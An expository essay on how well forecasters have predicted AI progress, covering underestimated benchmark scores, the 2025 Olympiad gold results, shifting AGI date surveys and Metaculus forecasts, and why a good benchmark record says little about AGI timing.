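Groups of forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would reach within a year on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The central estimate was about 13%, but the actual score was 50%.

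The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022 with AI specialists and superforecasters (people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests). The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores AI reached by mid-2025 on MATH and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

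Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't prove that the superforecasters were badly wrong. Several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent, because the same improvements in reasoning raised scores on all the mathematical tests. The panel may have made one large mistake rather than several. In 2026, the institute said that recent test results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

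This record is a reason to distrust the panels' forecasts of test scores, and it fits the older finding that trends predict better than opinion. It is a weaker reason to move the expert panel's median date for AGI, 2050, much earlier, because someone can underestimate how quickly AI will master mathematics problems and still be right that it will take decades longer to master the work of some occupations. The specialists did better than the superforecasters on the Olympiad question, but not by enough to show that specialists are good at predicting when AGI will arrive. Armstrong and colleagues found that earlier predictions of when AI would arrive varied very widely, showed no sign of converging, and did not visibly differ between experts and non-experts.

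### Predicted dates for AGI

Forecast dates for AGI have changed a great deal, and not always in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. They also report that the predicted time to AGI fell from about 50 years to about five in forecasts based on fixed criteria, such as those on the site Metaculus.

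Metaculus's forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, reaching August 2028 by July 2026, even though AI test scores kept rising. The wording of the question may explain part of the delay. A single system has to meet several conditions, including passing a demanding conversation test and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited practice. Developers have little reason to run these tests, so the date depends partly on when someone does.

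Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but the median date in a survey can't move by 48 years in one year unless at least one of the two dates was far off. Sarma and colleagues think the general move towards earlier dates means more because surveys, prediction sites and models based on computing power all show it. That is true only if these methods are fairly independent, but many of the forecasters follow the same news and read each other's work.

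Some early predictions have already failed. In 1965, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A forecast of AGI can fail once its date passes but can't succeed until AGI arrives, so the only results so far are failures. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

This also makes it hard to compare today's forecasters by their records. Kurzweil's date of 2029 and Schmidhuber's of 2040 are still possible, but that isn't evidence for either, because neither date has passed. Schmidhuber also predicted a radical change in computing around 2015. That date has passed, but the prediction was too vague to test the rest of his series. For now, a forecaster's record consists of predictions about computing power, test scores and products. A good record on these is a reason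 to trust the forecaster's next prediction of the same kind, but a much weaker reason to trust a date for AGI.
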